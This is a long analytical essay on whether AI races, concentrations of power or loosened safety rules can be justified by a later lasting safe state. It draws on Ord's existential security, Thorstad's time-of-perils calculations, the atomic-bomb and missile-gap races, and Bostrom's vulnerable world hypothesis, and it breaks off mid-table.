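# Racing and emergency powers in AI development, justified by a later safe state

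## The argument and what it has to show

Some people concerned with artificial intelligence (AI) believe that a dangerous step in its development can be worth taking because it leads to a lasting safe state. The step may be a race to build the most powerful systems first, exceptional power for one state or company, or looser safety rules. In September 2022 the researcher Carl Shulman wrote that the risk of human extinction will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries, if civilization survives that long. Two of the seven reasons that EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes from him concern AI. Systems that reliably do what people want would block threats from systems that do not, and AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman does not recommend a race in this forecast. But a government that accepted it, and feared that a rival would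 soon build a system nobody could control, would have an apparent reason to build its own system first and to test it less than it would like. A few dangerous years would seem worth risking for a billion safe ones.

The reasoning depends on seven terms. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including an irreversible tyranny. A safe state is a lasting condition in which the risk of such a catastrophe is very low. An exceptional measure is a race, a concentration of power or a loosened safety rule that people defend as a temporary means to a safe state. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or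 users intend, so an aligned system could pursue a dictator's aims as reliably as anyone else's. Lock-in is a distribution of power or a set of values that becomes practically impossible to reverse. Shulman's billion-year police would be an example, and any safe state probably involves some lock-in, at least of its own safeguards.

Put generally, the argument has five premises.

1. The present danger is grave: on the current course there is a substantial chance of existential catastrophe.
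2. A safe state is reachable, meaning that people could actually bring it about and keep it.
3. The exceptional measure raises the chance of reaching it, even after one subtracts the danger that the measure itself adds.
4. The measure ends when its work is done, or does no lasting harm if it continues.
5. No better alternative exists, such as a slower or more widely shared plan with as good a chance of success.

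Anyone who defends a particular measure has to establish all five for that measure. A grave danger is a reason to look for some way to avoid it, but that alone is no reason to prefer a race to a treaty. *Democratising Risk*, a chapter on how scholars study human extinction, counts among the field's open questions how to stop people from using these catastrophes to justify dangerous actions.

Estimates of the danger are high. The philosopher David Thorstad collects several in *High risk, low reward* (2023). The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilization a 50% chance of collapse by the same date, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction. These are expert judgments that can't be checked against past human extinctions, and they do not all measure the same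 thing. David Bernard's 2023 report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, *Charting the precipice*, mentions a forecasting tournament in which both experts and practised forecasters thought extinction from AI ten to a hundred times less likely than a global catastrophe from it. The difference matters because humanity might recover from the lesser disaster, while the appeal to a lasting safe state concerns losses from which it never could.

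### Existential security and the long reflection

The best-known description of a safe state is Ord's. In *The Precipice* (2020), he argues that humanity has gained the power to destroy itself while its wisdom has grown only falteringly, and that the next few centuries will test humanity. *What is existential security*, a post that collects passages from Ord, sets out his three-phase strategy, in which humanity reaches existential security, then goes through what he calls the long reflection, and then works to achieve its potential.

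Ord describes existential security as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". To get there, humanity has to preserve its potential by escaping immediate dangers and protect it by building lasting safeguards. Ord compares preserving to fighting the latest fire, and protecting to making changes so that fire never again poses a serious threat. He does not demand zero risk, which he thinks is impossible and perhaps counterproductive to attempt.

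How low is low enough? Suppose humanity cut the risk to 1% per century and held it there. It would then last another hundred centuries on average, which is only about 5% of the time it has already survived. A flat 1% is therefore no safe state. Now suppose that the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on. The chance of surviving every century, however many there are, is

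(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.46%.

Ord describes a risk budget that humanity has to spread over its entire future. The post adds that a constant annual risk could also suffice if it were tiny, since a risk of one in a hundred trillion per year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

Ord gives reasons to think a continuing decline in existential risk is less difficult than it looks. Institutions that investigate these risks, or a general growth in prudence, reduce the risk in many centuries at once, so constant effort could make the risk keep falling. The number of dangerous inventions may also be limited, in which case no new kinds of danger would appear after the last one.

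This is a high standard for an exceptional measure. A country that wins a race to AGI without causing a disaster has dealt with only one danger. Its lead might last a year or two, after which others would have the same technology. To reach a safe state, the winner would have to use its lead to create safeguards that still work after the lead is gone, so an argument for racing that covers only the victory is incomplete.

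The long reflection is the period in which people who are no longer in danger work out what sort of future is worth having, before they do anything irreversible about it. Ord places it after existential security because the question is hard and safety removes the hurry. The safe state therefore has to leave the question open. If the measure that ended the danger also locked in the values of whoever took it, little would be left to reflect on. Aligned AGI, which some expect to provide the security, could presumably speed up the reflection, perhaps so much that it would no longer be long, but somebody would first have to decide whose intentions the system follows. Some of the thinking that Ord places after existential security therefore seems to belong before it.

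### Why the danger has to end

The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now and will become very low, and stay low, if humanity survives the present period. The idea goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined technological civilizations on many worlds either passing safely through such a time or perishing in it. Thorstad's model, which builds on work by Ord, suggests that most of the value of surviving the present period depends on the hypothesis being true.

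Let every century that humanity survives have the same value *v*, and let every century carry the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity collects the first *v* with probability (1 − *r*), the next with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on without end. The sum of that series is the expected value of the future:

*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

With *r* = 0.2, the pessimistic figure Thorstad uses, the future is worth 4*v*, or four times the value of a single century. With *r* = 0.001, it is worth 999*v*.

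If someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged, the gain is *f*·*v*, whatever the level of risk. For example, when *r* = 0.2, eliminating this century's risk raises the value of the future from 4*v* to 5*v*, a gain of *v*, the value of one century. When *r* is higher, there is more risk to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel. This contradicts an assumption that Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) describes as common, that a higher risk is always more important to mitigate.

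Thorstad tries several ways to keep the value of reducing risk very large while holding the risk at 20%. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5*v*. If it grows with the square of that number, the same cut is worth 4.5*v*. An action that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth five-ninths of *v*, and even a 90% cut in all centuries would be worth only 45*v*. None of these values is small, but all are far below the astronomical values that writers on existential risk often have in mind.

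A later drop in the risk makes a far greater difference. Suppose the risk is 0.2 this century and 0.001 in every century after it. Humanity survives this century with probability 0.8, and survivors have *v* from this century and an expected 999*v* from later ones, so the expected total is 0.8 × 1,000*v* = 800*v*. Removing all of this century's risk would raise the total to 1,000*v*, a gain of 200*v*, compared with a gain of at most *v* under constant risk. This century's risk and the action are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the lower risk in later centuries.

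The drop also has to come soon and go deep. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, with 20% risk per century while the perils last:

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
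| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

(The draft's text at one point gives 160 centuries for a two-century peril followed by 0.1% risk, but the paper's formula gives 16.) Thorstad makes the pattern less surprising with a comparison. Someone who faces a 20% chance of death on each day of a weekend, with a long and happy life to follow, should do a great deal to survive the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted a whole year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and might do better to enjoy the time.

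Defenders of exceptional measures depend more on a later drop in existential risk than other people who want to reduce that risk. Thorstad allows that some precautions may be cheap enough to be worth taking for the sake of people now alive, and his model doesn't discredit these. A race adds danger now, and its defenders justify that danger by the safe centuries they expect to follow. If the risk stays at 20% per century after the race, the added danger will have brought very little benefit.

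### Whether the risk will fall that far

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Pessimists think the present is dangerous because new technology has given humanity unprecedented means of destruction. Future technology will presumably be even more powerful, so he argues that, by the same reasoning, the risk should rise. Anyone who expects such a large fall needs to explain what would cause it.

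Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity will grow wiser, and Ord lists civilizational virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad says this hope lacks detail and tries to estimate how much unity would help. If all nations acted as one, a government with 5% of the world's population would care about twenty times as many people as it does now, and the governments of China and India, with more than 15% each, would care about fewer than seven times as many. Even if this led a government to take existential risk twenty times as seriously, that large change would still be orders of magnitude too small. He thinks patience is no more promising, because although commissioners for future generations exist, voters may well reject a government much more patient than they are.

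Others hope that wealth will reduce the risks, because richer societies can spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the worst risks come more from technology than from consumption, and that countries tend to spend too little on safety when most of the benefits go to others. His asteroid example is a bigger problem for anyone who defends using dangerous means to reach a safe end. Full protection from a large asteroid would require the ability to deflect it. But Ord, who takes the risk from asteroids seriously, thinks deflection research is a bad idea, because the technology would also have military and mining uses and would be more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it.

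Space settlement would protect mostly against natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Ord estimates these at one in ten thousand over the next century, compared with one in six for all risks together. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence that controls all life on Earth but is stopped by a few settlers on Mars. Matthew Rendall (2024) replies in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that humanity, like other species, seems more likely to survive if it is widely distributed. This is plausible over a long enough time, and Thorstad grants that civilizations many light years apart might have years to prepare for a disaster spreading between them. But he thinks settlement on that scale is many millennia away, and by then a risk of 20% per century would very probably have ended humanity.

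None of this addresses the version of the hypothesis that matters most for AI, in which AI itself ends the time of perils, for instance by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage the other risks. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote because, he says, it raises too many questions for a paper of that length. But Shulman's forecast relies on AI for some of its most important steps.

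*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, argues that the risk from superintelligence should not be modelled like the risk from asteroids. An asteroid may strike in any century, so it makes sense to give each century its own risk. The arrival of superintelligence is closer to a single trial. If superintelligence is impossible, or if humanity survives the transition, that risk does not recur. A benign superintelligence might then neutralize the remaining risks as well. The argument seems right as far as it goes, and it is a real reason not to apply a constant 20% risk to AI in every century. But it assumes that if humanity survives the first superintelligence, it will survive all later ones, which is a large assumption.

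Bernard's report breaks the AI version of the time of perils into 18 premises, some about the danger and some about the value of the future. Several concern what an aligned system would have to do after its creation. It would have to be able to deal with the other existential risks, including wars between great powers, which may be harder to prevent than natural disasters. It would also have to stop anyone from deploying a misaligned rival, stay aligned indefinitely through every successor and every attempt to corrupt it, and stay out of the hands of people who would use it to do harm. Bernard also asks what freedoms people might have to give up for this protection.

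As an illustration, Bernard supposes that all 18 premises are necessary and independent. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 50% should then give all 18 together a probability of 0.00038%, and someone who gives each 75% should give them 0.56%. Bernard warns against taking these numbers literally, because the premises are correlated (a system able to prevent engineered pandemics is more likely to be able to stop a rogue AI) and some may be unnecessary. Someone asking only whether the risk will fall can also leave out the premises about animals, aliens and population ethics, which concern how good the future would be. Even with those qualifications, the calculation shows that a sketch of the future can be improbable as a whole when every step sounds likely.

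The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell thinks the later safe state doesn't have to be probable. In his view, a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation, whatever the other 99% looks like. Suppose, using the simple cases above, that someone puts 1% on a single century of peril followed by a risk of 0.1%, and 99% on a constant risk of 20%. Removing this century's risk is then worth 0.01 × 200*v* + 0.99 × *v*, or about 3*v*, compared with *v* under constant risk alone. If the later risk were 0.01%, it would be worth about 21*v*. But if the credence were one in a hundred thousand instead of 1%, the effect would almost disappear in both cases.

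So the dispute comes down to how much credence the hypothesis deserves, which Thorstad contests in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). In its strong form, the hypothesis says that risk is startlingly high now, will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and will then stay low for a million or a billion years. Thorstad argues that anyone can invent hypotheses with enormous stakes, such as a future dictator who tortures every living being for ages, and that most deserve negligible probabilities because they compete with one another and lack evidence. He thinks a claim needs supporting arguments to deserve a 1% probability. Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that people reasonably disagree about what is implausible to begin with, that he finds Shulman's case for eventual stability fairly plausible, and that Thorstad cannot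 treat his own starting probabilities as the default that everyone else has to argue against.

Yetter-Chappell seems right that neither side gets to choose the default. Thorstad seems right that "at least 1%" needs support. His paper left the AI version aside, so neither he nor his critics have given it the extended treatment it would need. A defender of exceptional measures could perhaps accept this, because a modest credence in a safe future may be enough to make existential risk a leading concern. Whether that credence is also enough to decide what to do about the risk is a separate question.

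### A large prize does not by itself favour haste

Suppose the time of perils hypothesis is true and the safe state is worth a thousand centuries or a million. It is tempting to conclude that nothing should stand in the way of reaching it as fast as possible. The conclusion does not follow. If two plans aim at the same safe state, its value multiplies both of them equally, and the better plan is the one with the greater chance of getting there:

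(1 − risk on the way) × (chance that the survivors establish the safe state).

In an invented example, a racing plan carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe on the way, and if humanity survives, the winner has a 50% chance of establishing a safe state. A cautious plan carries a 10% risk, but with no commanding leader, the survivors have only a 40% chance of agreeing on the safeguards. The chance of reaching a safe state is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 with racing and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 with caution, so racing is the better plan. If the risk of racing were 30%, its chance of success would fall to 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and caution would be better.

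The two plans are equally good when racing carries a 28% risk. It is hard to believe that anyone could estimate the danger of an AI race precisely enough to tell 20% from 28%. A larger prize doesn't make the estimate more precise or change which plan is better. It does increase the loss from choosing the wrong plan, which is, if anything, a reason to spend longer on the estimates.

In Thorstad's simple model, a century spent waiting is worth as much as any other, so delay matters only because of the risk humanity runs in the meantime. The expansion of the universe also carries whole galaxies out of reach every year, but Ord answers this argument for a "grand strategy of haste" in *The Precipice* by noting that the relative loss each year is rather slow. The remaining reason to hurry is that a pandemic or a nuclear war could happen during the delay, or a less careful developer could get there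 first. Those dangers belong in the cautious plan's 10%. If they raise it to 20%, caution comes to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and racing is comfortably better. A good case for haste is therefore possible, but it has to consist of evidence about these probabilities.

The example also gives no value to avoiding catastrophe without reaching a safe state, even though the survivors could try again. The probability of this outcome is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 under racing and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 under caution. If the survivors have a chance *q* of succeeding later, racing is worth 0.40 + 0.40*q* and caution 0.36 + 0.54*q*. Caution is then better when *q* is above about 29%, even with the original figures, which favoured racing. The value of a second chance depends on how the first attempt failed. A race that ends in a bitter stalemate may leave a lower *q* than a negotiation that runs out of time.

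The product does not account for rights. It gives 0.40 against 0.36 whether the risk falls on volunteers or on billions of people who never consented, and whether or not a government has to suspend civil liberties to carry out the plan. Even philosophers who give great weight to the far future do not usually think a higher number settles such a question. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that when the stakes are very high, one ought to choose an option close to the best, but they limit this claim to cases that meet several conditions, including that there are "no serious side-constraints", meaning no weighty duties that forbid the act whatever its results. Defenders of a race or a seizure of emergency power have to show, among other things, that it meets that condition.

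The calculation accounts for lock-in only if someone deliberately includes it. A regime that prevents every extinction by ruling forever through incorruptible machines has very low risk from then on, but it is itself an existential catastrophe by definition, so it has to count as a failure. If a quarter of the racing plan's successes in the original example were of this kind, racing's chance of success would drop from 0.40 to 0.30, well below caution's, even though humanity's chance of survival would be unchanged.

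## The race for the atomic bomb and the missile gap

Nobody knows how an AI race would end, but historians have had decades to study two past weapons races and compare what one side feared with what the other was doing. In both, able and well-meaning Americans believed that a totalitarian enemy was close to a decisive weapon, and helped their own country build it first. In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield (2022) argues that both groups were wrong about the enemy and that the main effect of their work was that the weapons were built sooner.

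### Szilard's fear and the German decision

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In the winter of 1938–39, two chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus. Szilard feared that Germany, having made the discovery, would also make the first bomb, and that Hitler would use even a temporary monopoly for conquest. In August 1939 he visited Albert Einstein to have him sign a letter to President Roosevelt. Edward Teller, who drove him there, recalled in an interview with the Academy of Achievement that the letter said nuclear explosives were possible and the Germans had been the first to know.

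Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who later worked at the Los Alamos laboratory, had a narrower aim. In a memoir passage quoted by Miller (2005), he recalls convincing himself that only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using a bomb, and that the Allies should never use theirs, even against Germany. He sought protection from one enemy in one war rather than a lasting safe state, so his case for the bomb should have lapsed when Germany was no longer a nuclear threat.

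Roosevelt approved a serious programme only in October 1941. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that German atomic bombs might start falling in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had seen no intelligence about the German work and assumed that German physicists knew what he knew. That summer the army took over the effort as the Manhattan Project, which cost about two billion dollars in total. Its spending peaked at 0.4% of American GDP.

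In the same months, Germany decided against pursuing a bomb on a large scale. According to the historian Mark Walker, German Army Ordnance judged that the research could not influence the outcome of the war and handed it to a civilian council. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* dates the end of the bomb idea to June 1942, when the physicist Werner Heisenberg expressed his scepticism to a military delegation. Belfield adds that Albert Speer, the armaments minister, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to matter, and that Germany was short of materials and labour. Research continued on a small scale. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, cite an estimate of 10 million marks for the whole wartime nuclear programme, while the V-2 rocket cost two hundred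 times as much.

Popp and colleagues use the costs and quantities of the real Manhattan Project to estimate how near Germany could have come to a bomb. They conclude that a uranium bomb was out of reach, because the American enrichment plants at one point consumed close to 1% of the country's electricity, and similar plants in Germany would have been easy targets for bombers. Germany might just have been able to build a few plutonium bombs by 1944, but only if it had begun an aggressive programme by about the middle of 1940, which it did not. Its total wartime output of uranium metal, about 13,700 kg, would not have filled one of the smaller American reactors. Nobody in Germany worked out how a bomb would function, whereas Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had done so in Britain within days in early 1940.

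Historians disagree about what this means for the "race". Walker considers the two projects comparable until the summer of 1942, and in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990) he calls the German effort a weapons programme whose team knew what it was doing. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*, replies that the Allies understood bomb physics far better by then. If Walker is right, there was a race for about three years until the Germans stopped, whereas Reed and his co-authors' view implies that there never was one. Nobody in Chicago could have known in 1942 which was true, and on either account the American effort began in earnest just as the Germans gave up.

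### Carrying on without a rival

Some of the evidence about Germany's bomb effort was in print. Popp and colleagues count about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in German journals during the war, many by people a bomb programme would have needed. Peierls studied this literature for the British early in the war and found it reassuring. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, pointed to a new German paper that suggested ignorance of a decisive matter, but he warned that the ignorance might be feigned. British atomic scientists had learned as early as the summer of 1943 that there would be no German bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), but the Americans did not accept what they heard.

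General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, had a reason to doubt it. British intelligence had failed to find a bomb programme, which is weaker than finding that there was none. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that an officer in 1943 thought a German crash programme as likely as not, and that spies would have noticed such a programme four times out of five. After they found nothing, his estimate should have been

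0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%.

That probability is too high to ignore if the bomb might fall on London. If the spies would have noticed 99 times in 100, the estimate drops to about 1%. By November 1944 the Allies were in roughly the second position, because a scientific mission travelling with the invading armies had inspected German laboratories and papers and found no sign of a bomb.

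Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that he asked to leave once he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, and that he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Intelligence officers forbade him to discuss his reasons. Among the colleagues he had asked, the most common reason for staying was scientific curiosity. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He also recalls that Groves said over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

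This account of Rotblat's departure may be too simple. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports a biographer's argument that Rotblat was partly pushed out, because the head of the British mission wanted to end a quarrel with Groves over foreign scientists. Rotblat also stayed for some eight months after the dinner that shocked him. But the project was built to deter Germany and hardly paused when Germany no longer needed deterring, which matters more here than his motives. Physics Today attributes this largely to inertia, and to the brutality of the war in the Far East. Arjun Makhijani found that high-level discussions had touched only vaguely on possible use against Germany, while officials had discussed a specific Japanese target, the fleet at Truk.

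Szilard stayed too, and by then he had a new argument, that the bomb could help bring about a lasting settlement. In January 1944, according to OSTI, the US government's archive of scientific reports, he urged Vannevar Bush, a senior science official, to speed up the work. He argued that unless someone used atomic weapons in the present war, the public would not grasp their power and would not "pay the price of peace". By July 1945 he was trying to restrain the bomb's use. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, he and his fellow signers told President Truman that with Germany's defeat "this danger is averted". Truman never received the petition, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

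### The missile gap

Twelve years later the Americans believed they were behind again. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In November a government advisory panel warned of a "missile gap" in the Gaither Report. The Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, perhaps as early as 1959, and thousands later in the 1960s. They feared that Moscow might be tempted to strike first or to demand concessions under threat, because American retaliation depended on bombers and enough Soviet missiles could destroy most of the bombers on the ground.

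Daniel Ellsberg, then a young economist, came across these estimates in 1958 at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. In his memoir, which Belfield quotes at length, Ellsberg recalls working seventy-hour weeks that first summer. He and another young colleague didn't join the generous pension plan, because they didn't expect to live to collect it. They thought they were saving the world from a surprise attack.

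In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four ICBMs, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. Ellsberg reasoned that the Soviets could have built many more missiles in the three years since their first test, and that they could have hoped to disarm America only in those years. Khrushchev had boasted of turning missiles out "like sausages", but he had passed up the chance, so Ellsberg concluded that perhaps he was not bent on world conquest. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. The four missiles burned liquid fuel and stood unprotected, and a government might decline to mass-produce a poor first model even if its intentions were not peaceful.

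The correction did not stop the build-up. Officials classified the new estimate above Top Secret, so most people working on the problem could not see it. By 1967 the United States had more than a thousand ICBMs. Belfield thinks the scare brought large missile forces forward by about five years. It also made their introduction dangerous. In October 1961 an American official announced in a speech that there was no gap, and the Soviet leaders seem to have taken this as a deliberate humiliation. The Cuban Missile Crisis followed a year later.

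### Was racing a mistake?

Belfield's claim can mean that the racers had a false belief, or that they made a bad decision. It is well established that their belief was false, but the record of 1939–1942 supports the scientists' decision. Germany had discovered fission and kept several of the world's best physicists, and its government was conquering Europe. One reader objected to Belfield that under such uncertainty one has to weigh the possible outcomes, including a Nazi monopoly. Belfield agrees that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", meaning given what they could know beforehand. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), which also argues against mistaken races, calls the scientists "surely right" to lead the sprint in 1942.

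This defence rests on ignorance of what the enemy was doing, so it weakens as people learn more. It does not justify continuing the bomb programme in 1945 or building more missiles after 1961. In both cases, people learned the truth and the programme continued anyway. Belfield suspects that stopping a sprint is harder than not starting one, and these cases support his view. They are a serious problem for the premise that an exceptional measure ends when its work is done.

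Belfield adds two more examples of mistaken fears. In the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, American officials estimated that the Soviets had hundreds of long-range bombers, when they had about thirty. The Soviet germ-weapons programme of the 1970s rested partly on the belief that America would cheat on the treaty it had signed. But governments also underestimate their rivals. American officials expected the Soviets to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, and they took four years. When a reader raised this, Belfield agreed that he had picked his examples as cautionary tales and had not tried to count how often each error occurs, so they do not show that such fears are usually false.

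His account of the harm is more speculative. He thinks the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, since no government would easily have spent so much in peacetime and Soviet spies relied on American work. If the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, the powers might have agreed to control it, but it might equally have first appeared during a later crisis or in Soviet hands.

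### A monopoly as a way to peace

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the bomb, which gave it a real chance to turn a temporary lead into a lasting safe state. There were two main ideas for how to do this.

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a US government plan based on an earlier report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. An international authority would own or control every dangerous step in atomic energy, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect all countries. No great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, once the controls worked.

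The Soviet Union answered with a plan to ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss inspection afterwards. Each side had reason to distrust the other's plan, because it might collapse halfway. The Soviets could have opened their mines and factories to foreigners while the Americans still had their bombs, or America could have destroyed its weapons with no way to check on anyone else. Moscow also refused to give up its veto and was already working on its own bomb. When the UN commission voted on Baruch's plan at the end of 1946, the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. Belfield cites scholars who blame a lack of American interest as well as Stalin's distrust.

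In *The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War* (1946), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that only a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons could prevent a nuclear war. He proposed that the United States and its allies form one and invite the Soviet Union to join. If it refused, they should pressure it with threats, even at the risk of war, while only one side had the bomb. Russell expected the Soviets to give way. He also thought that without such a government war would come sooner or later, and that it would be far worse once both sides had atomic bombs.

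Bertrand Russell was serious about threatening the Soviet Union with war. In a 1948 letter he accepted that such a war might leave western Europe overrun and ruined, but he still thought it worth fighting. He later denied having favoured a preventive war, then admitted in a 1959 BBC interview that he had, explaining that nobody can make a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called. Scholars still disagree about whether such a conditional threat amounts to advocating preventive war.

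Russell's reasoning has almost every part of the general argument for exceptional measures: a grave danger, a safe state, limited time to reach it and a measure for getting there in time. Its weakest part is the claim that nothing better was available. He expected a terrible war if the West let its atomic monopoly end, but the monopoly ended in August 1949 and that war has not happened. The threat might not have worked either, since America had only about fifty bombs in 1948 and Stalin could have responded by invading Western Europe. A world government imposed by ultimatum would also have had to hold down a resentful Soviet population, perhaps for generations, and could easily have become the tyranny it was supposed to prevent. By the mid-1950s Russell was campaigning against nuclear weapons alongside Rotblat.

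### Did deterrence keep the peace?

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, and no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Defenders of deterrence credit the bomb, arguing that if each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, neither gains by attacking. On this view, the race that Szilard helped to start led to a long peace, though not in the way he had planned.

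Eighty years without nuclear war are only weak evidence that the risk was low. If the risk had been 1% every year, the chance of avoiding war for all eighty years would still have been 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been 92%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one. Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "between 1/3 and even". If that estimate is roughly right, luck played a part in avoiding war.

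Deterrence is not a safe state in Ord's sense either, because nothing in it makes the risk keep falling. If the bomb kept the peace, it did so because both sides had it, which the racers had been trying to prevent. However, one of Belfield's readers points out that there have never been enough warheads to kill everyone. The races may have raised the risk of an enormous catastrophe without raising the risk of extinction much.

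### From bombs to AI

Belfield fears that people who worry about AI will one day repeat Szilard's step. They might come to think that a rival has more than a 10% chance of reaching AGI first, and then back a national sprint like those that advocates of a Manhattan Project for AI have since proposed. He put the cost of a sprint at 0.4% of American GDP, or about $84 billion a year. He wants strong evidence beforehand that the rival is sprinting too, and suggests watching for large purchases of computing power and for leading researchers who stop publishing. The second sign has a precedent, since the steady flow of German papers was among the best clues that Germany had no bomb project. But software is harder to count than missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites the engineer Missy Cummings's warning that a country can easily fake progress in AI and lure others into chasing it,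 much as Khrushchev did with his boasts about missiles.

The comparison fails because a misaligned superintelligence would endanger the people who built it along with everyone else. An atomic bomb does nothing until someone decides to use it, so in 1942 the Americans could treat a German bomb as the danger and their own as the protection. One of Belfield's readers concludes that a racer no longer needs an evil opponent, because if most of the danger comes from accidents, a well-meaning but careless rival is frightening enough. But the racer's own project could also cause such an accident. Good intelligence about Germany could have settled whether to race in the 1940s, whereas a government that knew for certain its rival was racing to build AI could still make things worse by joining in.

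The bomb once looked like a danger of this kind. German and American physicists wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Heisenberg could not promise Speer that it wouldn't. The Americans did the calculations before their first test and concluded that the fire could not spread, but nobody has a comparable calculation for a superintelligence.

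## Worldwide surveillance against dangerous technology

Szilard had to fear only a few governments, because an atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which individuals cannot make on their own. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, imagines that physics had allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Winning a race would then give no protection, because anyone could be a threat. Bostrom uses the example to ask whether humanity could survive some technologies only with near-total surveillance and a strong form of global government.

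### Easy nukes and the urn

In the story, Szilard discovers the trick and wants his colleagues to keep quiet. Few will listen unless he tells them why, but telling them spreads the secret. Suppose he and Einstein persuade Roosevelt to close every physics department. The dismissed physicists would wonder why, some would guess correctly, and scientists abroad would discover the trick independently. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might try to confiscate all glass and batteries, using informers, police raids on homes and execution on the spot for anyone who kept some. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build any more, and the danger returns as soon as the survivors' descendants relearn how to make sheet glass.

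Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and he thinks humanity has avoided a black one so far through luck rather than careful policy.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

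- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop virtually every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

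Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade, or anything equally bad. As a share of humanity, 15% is more than twice the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. Humanity could probably still recover, so devastation is well short of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis that concerns existential catastrophes, but he deliberately uses the lower threshold because he thinks people could reasonably accept drastic measures to prevent disasters much less severe than extinction.

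### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Type | Bostrom's example | Source of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | A few destructive people among the very many who could cause mass destruction |
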